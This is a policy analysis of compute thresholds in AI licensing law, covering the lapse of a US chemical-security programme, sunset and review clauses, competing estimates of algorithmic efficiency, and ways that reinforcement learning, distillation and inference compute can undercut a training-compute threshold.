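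All the duties ended at once when the programme's authority lapsed. CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS)* explains that the agency could no longer make sites report their chemicals, follow their security plans or admit inspectors. It had been inspecting about 160 sites a month, finding security gaps in more than a third of inspections, and checking about 9,000 names a month against the government's terrorist watchlist. Kelly Murray, who ran the programme, estimated four months after the lapse that at least 200 new sites had acquired dangerous chemicals. Murray (2023), in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty*, says the lapse also interrupted work on tougher physical and cyber standards and confused companies that had planned their security budgets years ahead. These figures come from an agency that wanted its powers back, but nobody disputes that the duties ended.

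Paul predicted that "nobody will notice" the lapse. He told Bloomberg Government (*Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*) that companies had had 20 years to strengthen their sites and would hardly tear down their fences. According to ICIS's *No end in sight for lapse of US chemical anti-terrorism program* (2024), he also argued that firms had protected expensive plants before the government got involved because they had to insure them. He is probably right about the fences, but the insurance argument is weaker. More than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of a high-risk site, and an owner has much less reason to pay for their safety than for its own equipment.

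Companies can't replace the watchlist checks, since only the government holds the list. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the sector in September 2026. Its report, *Chemical Security*, found that CISA officials and the industry representatives GAO interviewed considered the end of these checks the most serious loss. The programme had found 13 people on the watchlist among about 500,000 it checked. At that rate, the 9,000 names that now go unchecked each month would include about one match every four months. A match doesn't show that anyone was planning an attack, so this is modest evidence of harm, but the checks cost only about $500,000 a year.

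Representative Laurel Lee introduced an amendment to restore the programme through the annual defence bill, according to an industry interview published by 3E, but CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection* reports that it was still lapsed in November 2026. CISA expanded a voluntary advice service after the lapse, then cut most of its on-site assessments in 2025. Its active staff for chemical security fell from 214 to 52 in a year. The staff left during wider cuts at the agency, so the lapse alone didn't cause the drop, though officials might have found a programme required by law harder to shrink. The Department of Homeland Security rejected GAO's recommendation that CISA offer voluntary watchlist checks.

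In 2023 Mark Green, chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, had already asked GAO to study the effects of ending the programme when Paul blocked its renewal. "I guess we'll find out this way," Green said. Three years later there is still no good answer, because the reports and inspections that could have provided one ended with the programme. CISA has never assessed the effects of the lapse, and GAO found the old inspection data too unreliable to use.

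If an AI law lapsed, the regulator would lose the registration and regular tests that show what smaller models can do, and lawmakers would have less evidence each year for deciding whether to renew it. Drafters who want an end date could apply it only to the permits and let registration continue. Registration costs developers little, and it would let Congress see what it had given up by letting the permits lapse.

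### When a renewal becomes a bargaining chip

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about attacks, was set to expire after ten years. It lapsed briefly during the government shutdown of October 2025, apparently with limited effect, and Congress then extended it for a few months at a time, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026). Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Paul, who by then chaired the responsible committee, was insisting that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech. An AI licensing law with an end date would give any senator the same leverage.

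Congress also tends to renew expiring laws in bundles. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists transport programmes, farm programmes and health provisions that all needed action by 11 December 2026. Congress would probably extend a compute threshold in such a bundle by a few months without discussing it.

Judging by the cyber law, a short lapse does little damage when companies carry on much as before. AI developers might also carry on, but one that didn't could release a model's weights during a gap of a few weeks, and the copies could not be recalled after the rules were renewed.

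### Which way a lapse errs

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP when a law passes and that better methods cut that amount to a third each year. After two years the ability takes about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the agency lowers the threshold to 10^25. By year four it takes about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

If the agency's power expires at that point, the threshold freezes at 10^25, about 8 times too high. If the cut expires, the threshold returns to the original 10^26, 81 times too high. If the whole law expires, no threshold applies, and training a dangerous model costs a small fraction of what it did when Congress thought the risk worth regulating. All three lapses leave dangerous models uncovered, though this would matter less if the original threshold had been far too low, since a lapse might then mostly exempt harmless models.

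An expiring increase errs instead toward covering too many models, because the threshold falls back to a lower number if no one renews it. This could fix a problem in the FRONTIER Act, under which a careful official may be afraid to raise the threshold because only Congress can lower it again. If every increase expired after two years, the official would have to look only two years ahead, and a mistaken increase would end without a vote in Congress. The threshold still couldn't fall below 10^26.

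### Keeping the old threshold until the review is done

Drafters can also put a deadline on the review and keep the old threshold in force until the agency finishes. American law already treats individual licences this way. Under section 558 of title 5, if a company applies for renewal in time, its existing licence for a continuing activity doesn't expire until the agency has decided. Doing the same for a compute threshold would avoid a sudden gap like the one in July 2023.

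Keeping the old threshold in force when a review runs late also removes most of the pressure that makes a sunset clause attractive. Delay again helps developers who prefer that threshold, and the agency loses nothing by being late. This compromise is therefore much better than a lapse, but only a little better than a fixed threshold unless missing the deadline has some consequence.

Courts can order a late agency to finish its work, but they can't order Congress to vote, so the compromise suits reviews by a regulator better than renewals by lawmakers. The statute could also discourage delay by cutting the threshold by a fixed fraction, perhaps half, for each year the review is overdue. Developers who wanted to keep the old number would then have a reason to press the agency to finish. Small firms just below the threshold would bear some of the burden of the agency's delay, so the first cut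 should come only after a generous grace period.

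## How fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling

An agency revising a threshold, a drafter writing a formula and a legislature deciding whether to renew a rule all need to know how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. MIRI's draft agreement uses a factor of three a year. Published estimates range from a factor of 1.6 to about 60 a year, partly because researchers measure different things under the same name.

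### How researchers measure it

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by comparing how much training compute models from different years needed to reach the same performance. To do this, they need each model's training compute, its release date and a score that is comparable across years. Companies often keep training compute secret, and on most tests the best models get nearly everything right within a year or two.

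*The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026 by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models, describes two ways to measure how fast the compute needed for a given ability is falling. One is to pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and plot a line showing how steeply the compute falls over time. The other is to fit an equation linking compute, ability and time to many models at once, and work out the efficiency gain from the fit. The first method needs few assumptions, but each line may rest on two or three models. The second uses more of the data but gives wrong results if the assumed relationship is wrong.

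### About threefold a year up to 2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used an equation to estimate the threefold figure in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered models from about 200 papers and tested 25 more themselves, which gave them 231 with the data they needed. Each model had a score for how well it predicts the next piece of text in Wikipedia articles or the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English writing.

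The estimate starts from a known scaling law, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where L is the prediction error, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. It assumes that better methods make a model behave as if it had more parameters and more data, each by a factor that grows at a steady percentage rate every year. Since training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, the two growth rates add up to a growth rate for effective compute.

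By this method, the compute needed for a given level of error halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months). That is a fall by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. When Epoch later recalculated the interval on updated data, the central estimate stayed at about 3, but the range widened to between 1.5 and 64.

The figure has limits that matter for a licensing law. It covers only pre-training, not what developers do to a model afterwards. It is based on how well models predict text, which is quite different from how well they could help a novice with a pathogen. The equation also assumes that every lab in a given year has equally good methods, which Ho himself now calls "clearly false". Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that progress might be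 as much as nine times slower than the paper estimated. At that rate, the compute needed would halve every six years instead of every eight months.

### About sixfold, from a longer yardstick

By 2025, it was hard to find a test that could compare a 2023 model with a 2025 one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combines many tests into one scale. It fits a formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. In the formula, a model's score depends on the gap between its ability and the benchmark's difficulty, and is 50% when the two are equal. Two models can then share a scale without having taken the same test, as long as enough other models link the tests together.

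A second equation, C = k × ln(F) + b, converts ability to efficiency, where C is ability and F is training compute. The slope k is how much ability rises when compute grows by a factor of e, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same ability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). The central values were 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, which give a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, per year.

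The yearly factor depends heavily on k, because k is in the exponent. If k were half as large, the factor would be 36. To estimate k, the researchers needed families of models that differed in size but shared the same methods and data. They had enough information on only three, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each. These gave yearly factors of 5, 4 and 20, and the overall range ran from 1 (no progress) to 50. The researchers were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. When they looked at the models with the best methods for their time instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9.

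The study excludes distilled models, which are trained on the outputs of a larger model, because the larger model's compute would distort the relationship it measures. It also assumes that methods improve equally fast at every scale of compute.

### Sixteen to sixty times, for followers

Aaron Scher, the lead author of MIRI's draft agreement, estimated this rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, December 2025). He combined Epoch's compute estimates with scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a dozen score levels, he found the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line through them. The data ran from March 2023 to September 2025.

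The compute needed for a given capability fell 16-fold a year on Scher's median trend line. A mean using weights he chose was 57-fold, which he rounded to 60. After considering other studies, he estimated about 20-fold overall, with an 80% confidence interval of 2 to 200.

The higher figure depends heavily on one score level. The individual lines ranged from about twofold a year to about 30,000-fold a year, and the steepest was for a score of 45. Leaving out that level cuts the weighted mean from 57 to about 25. The first model to reach 45 was xAI's Grok 3, which took a very large training run, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute. Scher concedes in his full post that nobody discovered ten times better methods in that week, though he reports that the line stays steep without Grok 3.

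Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, objected in the comments that Grok 3 and the largest LLaMA 3.1 model were responsible for the result. Scher repeated the calculation without them and got a mean of 44 and an unchanged median of 16. Shah accepted that he was wrong about those models. He still thought the method overestimates progress, because later models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks and to use more compute on each answer. But he agreed that threefold is too low for this kind of progress.

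Scher and Shah then made surprisingly close forecasts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model trained with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, scored about 65 in September 2025. Scher predicted that a model trained with 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP would match it within a year. Shah, taking Scher's data at face value, predicted 3 × 10^23. These forecasts imply that the compute needed falls by a factor of 20 a year for Scher and 13 for Shah. Shah's interval, from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, still allowed for a factor of only four.

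### Why the answers differ, and which one a law needs

The three studies hold different things constant. A model's error in predicting text falls slowly. Benchmark scores also rise with training after pre-training, and developers can target them. The studies cover different years too. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in late 2024, after the data in the threefold study ended.

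The largest difference is between frontier progress, which is how much more a leading lab could get out of the same compute, and catching up, which is how little compute others need to reproduce an ability that some model already has. Followers have the advantage of knowing it can be done, and they can often copy published methods and train on text generated by the leader's model. Scher counts distilled models because existing models will by default help train later ones.

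A licensing law needs both rates at different times. Until some model can help a novice with a pathogen, developers have no such model to distill, so the frontier rate determines when the first one appears below the threshold. Ho points out that distillation doesn't let a developer reach abilities beyond those of existing models. Once a dangerous model exists and people can use it, the catch-up rate applies. A threshold that had tracked the slower frontier rate would then have to start falling much faster, after the law had already failed or nearly failed.

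Other researchers doubt that a single yearly rate exists. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without particular innovations and measured how much compute each one saved. Most reduced the compute needed by less than half. If the individual savings multiplied, one package of improvements would have cut compute by a factor of 21.7, but it cut compute by a factor of only 7.9.

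The transformer was the exception, and its benefit grew with scale. It needed about 8 times less compute than the older design to reach a modest standard and 29 times less for a stricter one. The researchers extrapolate to 77 times less at the scale of training in 2017. MIRI's team had credited the transformer with a single 7.2-fold saving. By the same extrapolation, two changes that help more at large scale, the transformer and a better balance between parameters and data, account for 88% of the gains the team could explain (on a logarithmic scale).

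If new methods save more compute at larger scales, a threshold may not need to fall as far as the yearly rates suggest. A method that saves a factor of 100 at 10^25 FLOP might save only a factor of 10 at 10^21, so it would help a small developer much less than a big lab. But the experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP, and the researchers had to extrapolate over at least five more orders of magnitude. They also didn't test the effect of better data, to which Ho attributes much of recent progress. He notes that if efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, although the two models' designs are not very different. He thinks better data, including text written by other models, accounts for part of that gain.

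Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. This is the most complete estimate from 2026 and covers all training, including the later stages, but he says it is rough and could easily change. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates about 1.6 times a year, but only for models of a fixed size trained on a fixed amount of data, which leaves out most of what Ho counts. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimated "maybe ~4x/year" in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

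Tenfold seems a reasonable working figure, though a regulator should plan for anything from threefold to twentyfold. None of these studies measured a dangerous ability. The compute a model needs to give useful help with a weapon might fall faster or more slowly than the compute it needs to reach a given average score on school-style tests and coding problems.

### A line at 10^26 after three years

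Suppose a threshold of 10^26 FLOP covers exactly the right models today, and the law must keep covering models of the same ability. If the compute needed for that ability falls by a factor of g each year, the threshold must fall to 10^26 / g^t after t years. The table shows the resulting thresholds and the cost of a training run at the three-year threshold, using the chip rental price that Heim and Koessler gave for 2024.

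| Yearly factor | Source | After one year (FLOP) | After three years (FLOP) | Cost of a run at that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Gundlach, fixed size and data | 6.3 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^25 | $17 million |
| 3 | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | $2.6 million |
| 6 | Ho, Denain and colleagues | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^23 | $320,000 |
| 10 | Ho's 2026 guess for Epoch AI | 10^25 | 10^23 | $70,000 |
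| 16 | MIRI, median | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^22 | $17,000 |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted mean | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^20 | $320 |

If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year and the threshold were lowered to match, the law would still regulate companies with a few million dollars to spend. If the compute needed fell sixtyfold a year, the law would cover anyone who could run one Nvidia A100 chip at its rated speed for 17 days. The two thresholds differ by a factor of 8,000.

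No legislature could responsibly write one of these rates into a schedule and leave it alone for three years. If Congress assumed that the compute needed falls 60-fold a year and the true rate were 3-fold, after three years the law would reach hobbyists whose models are 8,000 times too small to matter. If it assumed 3-fold and the true rate were 60-fold, the threshold would be 8,000 times too high. After one year, either error would be a factor of 20, which is bad but much easier to repair, so a schedule should run for only a short time between measurements.

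The evidence supports some automatic reduction. Every central estimate in the table except Gundlach's partial one is above 1.7, the point at which a threefold schedule starts to work better than a fixed threshold, provided the initial threshold was right. Drafters could write a threefold reduction into the statute as a modest default and leave faster cuts to someone who has looked at newer evidence.

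An index has a different problem, because its designers would have to choose among these methods. An index of pre-training efficiency might give 3, and one that counts distilled models might give 16. That choice alone would decide whether a university laboratory needs to register in 2029, even though it would look like a technical detail in an appendix.

The spread lets an official with discretion defend almost any decision. The official could use Ho's interval of 2 to 50 to justify a three-year threshold anywhere between 1.25 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^20. An Administrator could cite the low end to please developers or the high end to gain more control, and a court would struggle to call either unreasonable. The Center for AI Policy's 2025 clause lists algorithmic efficiency as a reason to act but doesn't specify how to measure it. A statute could limit the official's discretion by stating whether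 to track frontier progress or catching up, and on which tests.

The rate also affects how often the official has to act. If the agency could cut the threshold by at most a factor of ten at a time, it would need a new rule about every two years at threefold annual improvement, every year at tenfold, and about every seven months at sixtyfold.

The higher estimates also weaken the case for raising thresholds. Suppose again that a dangerous ability needs 5 × 10^27 FLOP and an official can revisit the threshold in two years. With threefold improvement a year, the official could safely raise the threshold to about 5.6 × 10^26. With tenfold improvement, the highest safe figure is 5 × 10^25, which is already below the 10^26 in the FRONTIER Act, so a careful official wouldn't raise it.

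### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

All of this assumes that training compute remains a usable guide to capability. Developers now have at least three ways to make a model more capable while barely adding to its training compute.

One of the training stages after pre-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models used to get about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in all later stages. Heim and Koessler relied on the same ratio, putting the later stages at 1%, when they proposed counting only pre-training. Around September 2024, new reasoning techniques made the later stages far more productive, which let developers cut pre-training compute by roughly a factor of ten and get the same performance.

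In Epoch's example, a developer might once have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on the rest of training. With the new techniques, the developer can get a similar result by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on the rest. The total falls about ninefold, from $202 million to $22 million, so a threshold set between the amounts of compute those totals buy would no longer cover a model of similar capability.

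Epoch concludes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks. OpenAI has not published the figures, so this is an outside estimate, though Epoch calls the direction very likely. Earlier GPT generations had each used about 100 times the compute of the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue that trend. Epoch's comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total research compute probably rose, since projections put its spending at about $9 billion in 2025, up from about $5 billion the year before.

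Epoch expected the effect to be temporary. By one estimate, compute for the stages after pre-training was growing about tenfold every four months, and at that pace it would soon match pre-training compute and then make up most of the total. So the next generation of models would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. A legal definition would capture that growth if it counted all training, but not if it counted only pre-training.

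*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) suggests counting later training only when it exceeds 15% of the original compute. The figure comes from scaling laws, which imply that 14.4% more compute lowers prediction error by about 2%, the smallest change that stands out from ordinary variation. The rule sensibly spares the thousands of people who make small adjustments to existing models. But scaling laws for pre-training don't predict what a different kind of training can add. In Epoch's illustration, the reasoning stage uses only 10% as much compute as pre-training, so the rule would ignore the technique that made a tenfold saving in compute possible.

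### Learning from a larger model

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and related ways of reusing models can save up to about ten times the compute. They cite Orca, which learned from GPT-4 and ChatGPT and used a tenth of ChatGPT's compute, and MiniMA, which used a fiftieth of its teacher's. The tenfold figure is rough, because some of their evidence concerns the size of the distilled model rather than the compute used to make it, and in one set of experiments the best distilled models saved only 60%.

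A lab could train a teacher with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, never release it, and sell a model distilled from it with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos call this the "incognito" model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the lab would still count as a frontier developer because it trained the teacher, but its safety framework wouldn't have to cover the model its customers use. The EU's total includes compute used to generate synthetic data. But by Pistillo and Villalobos's reading, the AI Act doesn't address reuse, so the teacher's own training isn't counted.

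Two proposals would bring more distilled models under regulation. One would cover any distilled model whose teacher was above the threshold. The other would apply a threshold ten times lower to distilled models, or 10^25 FLOP in the US and 10^24 in the EU. The lower threshold looked manageable at the end of 2024, when fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model above 10^24 FLOP. But distillation takes few resources (a team of six built Orca), so that number could grow quickly.

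Both remedies also work best when one company owns both models. A startup that trains on answers from a rival's private model doesn't know how much compute the rival used, so it can't report that amount or tell whether it was above the threshold. The regulator would have to ask the rival, or assume that any undisclosed teacher model was above the threshold.

### Spending compute on the answer

The third route is to use more compute during inference, when someone runs the model. A developer can have the model write a thousand answers and pick the best, or let it reason for longer.

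Pistillo and Villalobos estimate how much training compute can be traded for inference compute, starting from the amount of inference a model normally uses. Developers usually increase parameters and data together. Training compute grows with the product of the two, while inference compute grows only with the parameters, so normal inference compute rises roughly with the square root of training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally uses about 10^11 FLOP per request.

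| Extra inference per request | Equivalent saving in training compute |
|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 times normal | About 100 times |
| 100,000 to 1 million times normal, mathematics and coding only | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

A developer who runs a model trained with 10^24 FLOP at 10^14 FLOP per request, a thousand times the normal amount, might get the performance of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. For most tasks the benefit levels off after that. In a test on mathematics problems, ten times as many attempts helped about as much as five times the training compute. These rates are based mainly on work from 2023, before reasoning models, and on experiments not designed to measure them.

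Pistillo and Villalobos would add the training equivalent of any excess inference to a model's total. They concede that this would be hard to enforce for mathematics and coding, where extra inference can replace so much training that hundreds of small models could qualify. A more basic problem is that users can choose how much compute to use on each request. The same model could be above the threshold for one request and below it for another, so the developer couldn't know its status when applying for a permit.

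Cost gives some protection, since no company can afford to serve millions of customers at a thousand times the normal compute, but it gives less against someone who needs only a few answers. Scher cites an experiment in which language models produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Plenty of criminals could still afford an attack at a hundred times that price.

Inference also distorts the efficiency estimates. Scher checked his trend against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months later and scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute, a pace equivalent to a 40-fold drop in compute per year. But it costs more to run because it reasons at length before answering. Without their final training, the two models were close in ability. Under a law that counts only training compute, the whole difference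 would be attributed to better training methods.

### What a regulator could observe

Developers of the leading 2026 models don't publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it, and errors in those estimates carry over into the efficiency figures. An early version of Scher's analysis put the yearly fall in compute at 200-fold because Epoch's database had the wrong compute for a couple of models. Scher also had to leave out private models without good estimates, including o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. An agency that relied on public data would know most about open-weight models and much less about those from the leading American labs.

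A licensing agency could require developers to report the missing numbers. A useful report would list the compute for pre-training, the compute for later training (including the attempts the model makes while learning), any models whose outputs went into the training data, and the most inference the developer expects a customer to use. Data-centre operators could help check the total, though they can't easily tell one large training run from a hundred experiments without seeing what is being run.

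Developers above the threshold would file these reports, but the model that reaches a given capability with the least compute is quite likely to be below it. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp was on Scher's efficiency frontier at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and Qwen3-30B-A3B was close to it at under 10^24. A 10^26 threshold would not require a report on either model, even if an American agency had authority over their Chinese developers.

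An agency could download models with public weights, test them for the abilities that worry it and estimate their training compute as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (fragments of words). The parameter count is visible, and developers often disclose the amount of data. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would come to about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The agency could then measure directly how little compute a listed ability takes, at least among public models. It would miss private models and any compute spent on an undisclosed teacher model.

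An agency could also train models itself. At Heim and Koessler's prices, four runs at 10^21, 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP would cost less than $800,000 in chip rental. The runs would give an up-to-date value for k, the number that caused most of the uncertainty in the Rosetta Stone estimate. Government staff would probably use older methods than the leading labs, so the results would tend to understate what the best developers can do.

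Benchmark data can also be used to detect a sudden change in the pace of AI progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues simulated a doubling of that pace and found that their method usually detected it within two or three months. In simulations with no change, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. On real data, it found a break in April 2024, after which ability grew nearly twice as fast. Because false alarms are so common, a detection shouldn't change a legal threshold by itself, but the law could require the agency to respond with an early review. The agency would still have to find out whether better methods or more compute had caused the faster improvement.

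## Whether the line should hold to one level of capability or follow the most advanced models

Which way an agency should move the line as training methods improve depends on what the line is for. If Congress is worried about a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, the line has to fall, because the compute needed for that ability keeps falling. If Congress is worried about abilities that no model has yet shown, the line can rise, because those abilities will probably appear first in the largest training runs, which keep growing. Two people who accept the same efficiency estimates can therefore disagree about whether to raise or lower a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

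People who argue about compute thresholds often don't say what the thresholds are for. In 2024, Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, described two paths for them and disliked both. If regulators raised the line along with the largest models, the law would apply only to a few big companies, while smaller ones would soon reach the same capabilities with far less compute. If regulators held the line at 10^26, much of the industry would eventually come under government oversight. Ball's complaint about a rising line makes sense only if the law is meant to cover a fixed level of capability. A legislator who just wants each new generation of models tested would expect smaller companies that catch up later to be exempt.

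Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, also from 2024, bases its case for a compute line on "anticipated" risks, meaning dangerous abilities that models lack today but may soon develop. A regulator would set the line between the compute used for one generation of models and the next, and require tests of every model above it. If the tests found nothing dangerous, the regulator would raise the line and wait for the next generation. The article explicitly sets aside the question of what to do when smaller models gain dangerous abilities.

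### What a rising line would exempt

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. A threshold that kept up with that growth would rise from 10^26 FLOP to 5 × 10^26 after one year, 2.5 × 10^27 after two and 1.25 × 10^28 after three. Across Epoch's interval, the three-year figure would be between 6.4 × 10^27 and 2.2 × 10^28. A threshold tied to a fixed level of capability would instead fall from 10^26 to 10^23 over the same three years if better algorithms cut the compute needed for that capability to a tenth each year. The first threshold would then be 125,000 times the second.

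The rising line would exempt some very capable models. A model trained in the third year with 10^27 FLOP would fall well below it. Even if methods had improved only threefold a year, training an equivalent model with today's methods would take 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. That is over 50 times the compute used for xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch knows of, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A legislator could defend the exemption only if testers had found the abilities of such models harmless, or if society had learned to cope with them.

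Fivefold annual growth may not last either. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Developers can't keep enlarging their biggest runs twice as fast as that unless they put an ever larger share of the world's chips into single runs. If the largest runs slowed to 2.5-fold growth, a line that followed them would reach only 1.6 × 10^27 operations after three years. A statute that fixed the rise at fivefold a year would put the line eight times higher, possibly above every existing model.

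Drafters can avoid guessing the growth rate by using a relative threshold, such as a tenth of the largest run to date. With Grok 4 as the largest run, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 today, half the usual American figure. This rule would therefore start by lowering the threshold, although people usually associate the approach with raising it.

### Wider access and a longer lead

Better methods help both small and large developers. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given amount of money buys better performance over time, so the developers who spend the most can reach levels of performance no one has reached before.

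In this model, a developer spends i dollars and gets b = f_h(i) operations, where f_h is the compute that hardware delivers for the money. Those operations produce an AI model with performance p = f_a(b), where f_a is algorithmic efficiency. Both functions improve every year, so the cost of reaching a given performance falls faster than the compute required.

Suppose an ability first takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, which would cost about $350 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 price. Suppose also that methods improve tenfold a year and that chips deliver twice as many operations per dollar every two years, as Pilz and colleagues report. The ability would then cost about $25 million after one year, $1.8 million after two and roughly $120,000 after three, when a university department might be able to afford it. A company that still spent $350 million on a run after three years would get about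 2,800 times as much effective compute as it did at the start.

Only the better methods are a reason to lower a compute line, since cheaper chips don't change how many FLOP an ability takes.

In practice, leading developers also spend more each year and keep their best methods secret. OpenAI published the design and data of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about how it built GPT-4. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect the biggest spenders to keep finding new abilities, including dangerous ones, before other developers do.

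### Time to prepare

The best argument for letting the line rise is that a new ability takes time to spread. If a few large developers reach it first, a regulator can make them test their models and report what they find. Governments can then use what Pilz and colleagues call the "critical period" to prepare. Software companies can use the strongest models to find and fix vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. For biological weapons, governments can control laboratory equipment and have DNA synthesis companies screen customers' orders. If those measures work, the regulator doesn't need to keep lowering the line to cover smaller models that gain the ability.

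Several things could shorten this period or make it useless. Defence may be harder than attack. Pilz and colleagues point out that a very good protein model may still fail to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a slightly worse one. The leaders' advantage may also disappear if performance reaches a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better reader would add little now. Similarly, once a model can take a novice through every step of making a weapon, a stronger model may not help defenders much more, although large companies could still run more copies.

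The period ends immediately if a leading developer publishes its model's weights or someone steals them. Neither lowering nor raising the line can help after that, so any safeguard has to apply before release. A developer may also fail to notice an ability until the model is public. And some dangerous tools may never pass through the large developers. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, took about 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year.

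If a leading lab built a model it couldn't control, it might sensibly refuse to deploy it, but it couldn't use the model for defence either. Meanwhile, other developers would still be getting closer to building their own. A pause among the leading labs would have the same weakness, because more companies would be able to break it every year.

In October 2026, Epoch reported that the best open-weight model on its index of cyber abilities, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. That lag is long enough to fix a lot of software, but Congress rarely passes a law that quickly, and setting up a screening system for DNA orders would take longer still. The lag may also differ in biology, where nobody has a comparable index.

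So far, ordinary Americans don't seem to have suffered from the spread of cyber abilities. Polls by Epoch and Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident since Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. This is mildly reassuring, but three months is a short time, and people may not know about attacks on companies that hold their data.

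### Counting the models above each kind of line

The number of models a line covers affects the regulator's workload. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast this number to 2028 in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They estimated the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that developers would use 40% of it to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023, and ran the calculation a thousand times with varied assumptions.

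The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Models covered | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| All models above 10^25 FLOP released by the end of the year | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| All models above 10^26 FLOP released by the end of the year | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| All models above 10^27 FLOP released by the end of the year | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |
| New models in that year with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

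The first three rows count all models to date, while the last counts one year's releases, so the rows aren't directly comparable. The medians imply roughly 34 new models above 10^26 in 2028 alone, against 15 under the relative threshold. The yearly number keeps growing under a fixed line but stays at 14 to 16 from 2025 to 2028 under the relative one, though the intervals are wide. An agency could plan its staffing around that steadier number. A line rising fivefold a year from 10^26 would reach 10^28 in under three years. The median for 10^28 is three models by the end of 2028, and the interval includes zero.

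Kumar and Manning checked their method by "forecasting" 2020 to 2023, and the real counts all fell within their intervals. But they had fitted the model to data that included those years, which makes the test weaker. Their data also leave out models that Epoch doesn't consider notable, so the true numbers could be higher. On the other hand, a national law wouldn't apply to every foreign model.

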